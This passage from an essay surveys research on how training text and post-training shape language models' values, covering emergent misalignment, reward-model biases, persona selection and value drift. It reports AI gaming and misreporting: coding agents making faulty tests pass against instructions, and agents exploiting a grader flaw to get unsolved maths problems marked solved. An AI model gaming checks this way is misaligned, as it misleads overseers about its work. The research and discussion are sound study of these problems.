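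This result counts against the fear that stories about HAL 9000 corrupt assistants directly. Models seem to learn the villain character from web text, but it may take training text closer to an assistant's own answers to make the assistant act like that character. The experiment does not show whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style made the difference. The search also used a substitute corpus, because the developers of the four models have not published their training data.

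Emergent misalignment does not always occur. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and stopping fine-tuning early usually avoided it while keeping over 90 per cent of performance on the intended task. Vetter and colleagues, however, produced it in all four of their models, at rates of 17 to 35 per cent.

Pretraining on better text about AI did not protect models from becoming misaligned during later fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and every model became misaligned on every dataset. The model that had seen examples of well-behaved AIs throughout pretraining recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Five billion tokens of good examples had changed the model's default predictions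 of how an AI behaves, but fine-tuning on a small set of bad answers could still change them.

### Whether moral knowledge survives

The way models recover after giving cruel answers suggests that they could still identify what people would condemn when they gave those answers, rather than that they had lost the ability to tell right from wrong.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. The models' average harmfulness rose to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, counting only the worst of ten answers to each question. In a test of stated intentions, they scored 0.92 for preferring harmful options. After the researchers trained the models on correct answers to the same trivia, the score for intentions fell to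 0.09, and harmfulness fell to 0.43 on average and to 0.18 in the largest model. Nothing in the correct answers shows that cruelty is wrong, so the models must have retained most of what they needed to behave well. Wang and colleagues similarly restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples.

The misaligned models also described themselves as more harmful than before, which suggests that they could still apply the concept of harm. Their answers to a moral questionnaire moved away from the original models' answers, most clearly on care and harm, although the shift was weaker and less consistent in models trained on insecure code. The shift does not necessarily mean that the models lost moral knowledge, because respondents rate how well each statement describes their own opinion. A model playing a cruel character should give cruel answers even if it knows what other people think.

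*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports more mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on six kinds of bad example, then asked each model whether it was more like a well-behaved AI or a misaligned one. The models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96 per cent of the time. Those trained on insecure code and on bad legal and security advice never chose it, although they also gave many harmful answers.

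When the insecure-code model had to pick out its own answer from a pair, it was right 97 per cent of the time if its answer was harmless but only 14 per cent of the time if it was harmful. It could evidently still distinguish the two kinds, since it usually picked the other answer when its own was harmful. So how a model describes itself is a poor guide to how it behaves, even when it has the relevant moral concepts.

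The evidence for damaged knowledge comes from the models' ratings of how harmful answers were. All six models rated harmful answers as less harmful than the judge did, and harmless answers as more harmful. Fine-tuning may have distorted their standards, but people and models also tend to give ratings near the middle of a scale when they are unsure, and Weckauff and colleagues could not rule out that explanation.

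Activations give more direct evidence that at least one distinction survives fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) takes a direction for honesty from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model and adds it to the activations of a version made misaligned by fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The misaligned model's score on a test of honesty rose from 46 per cent to between 75 and 79, depending on the method, compared with 56 for the original model. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 41 per cent to between 21 and 24. The direction would be unlikely to have worked so well if fine-tuning had scrambled how the model represents honesty. But about half of the misalignment remained, so fine-tuning had changed more than the model's honesty.

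None of these tests separate a model's moral knowledge from the character it is playing, because they measure its own answers, opinions or conduct. We could separate the two by giving a misaligned model the stories about kept and betrayed secrets and asking it what most readers would think of each character. If it predicted readers' reactions as well as the original model did, but then advised a user to sell a friend's secret, its conduct would have changed without any loss of moral knowledge.

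## What later training keeps of the values learned from text

Most post-training aims to make a model helpful and polite, but it can also change the model's values, even though it uses far less text than pretraining. To find out how much of an assistant's default values came from its pretraining corpus, researchers can give different base models the same post-training and look for differences that remain. They can also track one model through post-training to see which values change.

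### Love and freedom in reward models

Much post-training relies on a reward model, a language model that developers have retrained to score answers instead of writing them. They collect pairs of answers to the same request, have a person or another model choose the better one, and adjust the reward model so that its scores r predict those choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

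Developers then train the assistant to give answers that a reward model scores highly. The scores should reflect the preferences of whoever made the choices the reward model was trained on. But a reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, and may keep some of that model's values.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. Some of the same researchers had earlier asked such models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

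The larger study used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. It scored words from a psychologists' dictionary that separates achieving one's own goals ("success", "freedom") from relationships with others ("love", "friends"). Llama-based models ranked words for achievement and freedom higher than Gemma-based models did, and words for love and friendship lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models were not simply giving high scores to familiar words. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

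Gemma-based and Llama-based models both valued relationships and achievement. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had an average of five words for relationships and none for achievement. Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33, so they also favoured relationships overall. Confucius and Xunzi similarly both valued loyalty to a father and righteousness but ranked them differently. A model will learn from almost any large body of text that love and freedom are good, but how it ranks them seems to depend on which base model the developer starts from.

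A second dictionary gave less clear results. Gemma-based models ranked words for loyalty higher as answers to both "the best thing" and "the worst thing", so the higher rankings can hardly mean that these models valued loyalty more.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues then compared the probabilities that the underlying language models, small versions of Gemma and Llama, gave to the same words. The same difference appeared in the base models and in the versions trained to follow instructions, so it existed before post-training.

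They also used a result from the mathematics of post-training. Developers usually reward good answers but penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. Under those conditions, the ideal trained model gives answer y to request x with a probability proportional to

π_start(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

Here π_start is the original model's probability and β sets how much the reward counts. The formula also works in reverse, since for any two models some reward would turn the first into the second. Apart from a constant, that reward is proportional to log q − log p, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to an answer. Christian and colleagues could therefore treat Llama as a trained version of Gemma and ask what that training would have rewarded.

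The plain log-ratio exaggerates differences between answers that neither model would ever give. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5. The log-ratio is 1.6. A meaningless string with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a log-ratio of 6.9. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

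With these invented figures, "Freedom" scores 0.48 and the meaningless string almost zero. In an actual comparison of a small Llama model with a small Gemma model, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 shared words and word fragments, and "Love" came second from the bottom, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-trained Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

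This is good evidence that the ranking comes from pretraining, but it does not show which text was responsible. Llama and Gemma differ in design and training method as well as data, and Christian and colleagues did not train base models on different corpora. Favouring certain one-word answers also differs from judging how to treat a friend.

### How much preference data it takes

To see whether post-training removes the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same settings and data. With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With a larger dataset, the two models came close together after about 100,000 pairs.

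A third base model, Qwen, favoured relationships even more strongly than Gemma, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with either of the other models. Two published reward models still differed after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developers had used a method meant to preserve the original model's ability to write, which may have preserved its values too.

A hundred thousand comparisons of 1,000 tokens each would total only 100 million tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. The pairs were not chosen to teach anything about love or freedom, and a smaller set written for that purpose might have worked better.

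The formula for the ideal trained model helps to explain why some defaults survive. For two possible answers A and B,

π_new(A) / π_new(B) = π_start(A) / π_start(B) × exp(β(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model scores two responses equally, their relative probability stays the same as it was after pretraining. Post-training therefore preserves a ranking of values wherever the reward does not distinguish between them. The base model can also influence the result in two ways, as the starting point for the assistant and possibly for the reward model.

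### Values in example answers

Training on example answers can quickly change a model's judgements on contested issues. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) trained four Llama and Qwen base models and checked during training how they answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

Some models learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with earlier OpenAI models, and others from Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks. On immigration, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers from a small Llama model by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points. Each dataset moved the models towards its own mix of views, and a small Qwen model changed similarly. Developers use both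 datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so they may change a model's politics without intending to.

The next stage of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a pair tended to express similar values and differ in style or length, so the model could learn little about values from them. But one of their three training methods raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points, so their description of the changes as minimal is too strong.

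They also generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training a small Llama model to prefer the supportive answers, using a method called DPO, raised its support on immigration by 53 points. Training it to prefer the opposing answers moved it only partway toward opposition, because it had seldom opposed immigration before. Another method, PPO, changed almost nothing at its usual settings, since it penalises departures from the starting model.

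*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through every stage of its post-training. Each of the 43,960 test requests forced a choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness and sensitivity about mental health. Another model judged which value each answer favoured, and the researchers then ranked the values with the formula that reward models use. Values related to safety rose when Olmo 3 learned from example answers and fell when it learned from pairs of answers. The final stage, which rewarded automatically checkable answers, changed little.

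Some of this movement may reflect how often a model refuses requests, because a refusal counts in favour of many of the safety-related values. A model that refuses more will seem to care more about children, trauma and intellectual property. In a second version of the test, written to avoid refusals, the values still tended to move together, but less strongly.

The researchers could predict the changes somewhat better than chance by averaging over the post-training data. A random 1 per cent of a dataset gave similar predictions, which suggests the values were spread throughout it. Post-training data can therefore be redundant too, and deleting a few bad examples may not remove a value that the rest of the dataset also encodes.

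These studies mostly concern contested judgements and broad priorities. Neither measured whether post-training changed a model's view of betraying a friend. Post-training probably has much less effect on that view, since hardly any example answers recommend betrayal.

### Going back to the pretraining text

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, because predicting text well and compressing it well come to the same thing. If a small amount of new data disturbs the model, they derive that

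|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

where |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and post-training datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are how much worse the model becomes at compressing each. If the pretraining text were 10,000 times larger, the disturbance would damage what the model learned in post-training 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further.

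The derivation treats the datasets as if the model compressed them together, but a model trains on them one after another, and the most recent data can have a large effect. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation also depends on an untested assumption about how the data are distributed.

In one experiment, researchers saved copies of a model at three points while it learned from example answers. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one was easier in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a very small margin. This may be only because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

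In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but became negative faster and ended up more negative. The change then slowed, which they interpret as a sign that the models were close to their pretrained state. They found the same pattern with safe and unsafe answers, and it was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Some decline was to be expected because the second stage explicitly taught the opposite behaviour, but that doesn't explain why the decline was faster after more positive training.

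The reversion also depends on the new examples. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), examples that differ most from what the model would have predicted cause more of it.

Olmo 3 gives a partly conflicting result. Training on example answers made the model safer, and training on its developers' preference pairs then made it somewhat less safe. Training instead on 16,000 of these pairs with the better and worse answers swapped changed the model's values more, and toward greater safety. So it was easier to move the model further in the direction it had just moved than to move it back. At least under some training methods, models may resist reversal of their most recent change, and may not always return toward the values they learned in pretraining.

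When a model does revert toward its pretrained behavior, the effects depend on what the pretraining text supports. Web text and post-training both teach that betraying a friend is wrong, so a model that lost some of its post-training should still classify betrayal as wrong. But comparatively little web text shows someone refusing to explain how to make a weapon, and a base model continues weapon-making instructions as it would any others. Refusals are therefore likely to be more fragile than moral knowledge.

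### Choosing a character

*The persona selection model*, a 2026 essay by Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic, extends the character explanation of emergent misalignment to post-training in general. Every example answer counts as evidence about which character from the pretraining text the assistant is. We can write this as

P(c | examples) ∝ P(c) × P(y₁ | x₁, c) × P(y₂ | x₂, c) × …

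where c is a character, P(c) is its probability before post-training, and each y is an answer to a request x. Characters who would have given those answers become more probable. On this account, the assistant's ordinary decency comes mostly from the decent characters in the training text, and post-training mainly has to pick them out.

Researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. When Anthropic wrote the start of a thought about a "secret goal" for Claude Opus 4 to complete, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Post-training probably never rewarded that goal, but it is a common example in writing about dangerous AI.

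A commenter on *the persona selection model* objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if training on such code had left models well behaved, supporters could have said that the models had correctly inferred a careless programmer. A co-author of the essay replied that the code in those experiments looked deliberately harmful, and that the bird result would be much harder to explain the other way round. The commenter largely conceded the point about the birds.

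The formula suggests that the rarity of malicious programmers matters less than the commenter supposed. Suppose malicious programmers are a thousand times rarer than careless ones, but 1.8 times as likely to produce each example. Malice is then the more probable explanation after 12 independent examples, since 1.8¹² is about 1,160, and the datasets contained thousands of examples. The objection works only if a careless programmer would write such code just as reliably, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Predictions made before an experiment would be more convincing than explanations given afterwards.

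Others doubt that the account will hold as developers use more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing long tasks. A commenter drawing on the scenario *AI 2027* expected such training to distort the assistant's character gradually, for example by stretching what counts as honest, until it no longer resembled anyone in the pretraining text. Anthropic accepts that this could happen but reports that the account did not seem to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially.

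Post-training also seems to do more than choose among existing characters. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide the assistant's task. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's words with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of this test, its base model generally gave both outcomes about equal probability. So post-training had created a preference that affected even text outside the assistant's voice. Anthropic suggests that the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, but also considers that the model may have acquired preferences of its own.

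### Cheating in company

If an assistant behaves like a character drawn from human writing, it may also pick up how people behave when their colleagues cheat. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments on a total of 20,111 AI agents that write software, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by making the program return the wrong answer for that one case. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

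Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier work, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each piece. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The agents' instructions included the rule against cheating, so they did not cheat out of ignorance. They may have concluded that an accepted cheat meant the rule no longer applied, and their written reasoning often cited the acceptance. But many agents also copied cheats marked as rejected. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them still cheated. The record also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

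An honest teammate's warning in the team chat had much more effect before a cheat had been accepted than afterwards. Of the agents who were warned, 20 per cent copied an unmarked cheat, while 82 per cent copied an accepted one. The habit carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. It nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, which suggests that it depended on the context rather than a lasting change.

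Vaid's explanation is that models learn conformity from human text. Psychologists have long known that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. If Vaid is right, the same corpus can teach a model that cheating is wrong and that people often cheat when everyone else does.

However, not every model copies a cheat after seeing one accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9 to 86 per cent after it saw one, and another OpenAI model's rose from 17 to 58. These models probably learned from much of the same web text, so post-training is a likely source of the difference, though Vaid could not test that. In another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

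The offence was also fairly mild. Working around a broken test harms nobody directly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But something similar happened without a planted cheat in a Google DeepMind experiment described by the newsletter Import AI (2026). A hundred agents were working on 71 open mathematical problems and had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure.

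### What to expect from text and what to train for

A developer can expect a base model to have learned that betraying a friend is wrong, and to be able to write a character who would not do it. Training the model on a modest set of good example answers should be enough to make it respond as that character would, because the examples do not have to teach loyalty from scratch.

How an assistant ranks shared values needs more attention. Every base model has some default ranking, which ordinary preference data may leave unchanged. A developer who cares whether an assistant puts a user's freedom above their relationships needs training pairs whose answers differ on exactly that point. Developers should also check what their example answers imply about contested questions, because a dataset meant to teach instruction-following can settle the assistant's position on immigration within a few hundred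 steps.

Some good traits for an AI are rare in human writing because people have never needed them. Anthropic's examples include being comfortable with being switched off, with having no lasting memory and with working with many copies of oneself. It recommends adding text that describes an AI with such traits to the training data. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, this approach changed models' choices, even after post-training.

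Models also have to be trained and tested, preferably in groups, on keeping to a rule when others profit from breaking it. One could adapt Vaid's method to the friend's secret. An agent would handle a user's private messages, with instructions to keep them confidential, and see a record of a teammate finishing faster by passing one on. The record would mark the disclosure as accepted in some trials but not in others. Results would show whether agents keep a commitment that text teaches so thoroughly more reliably than a rule about software tests.
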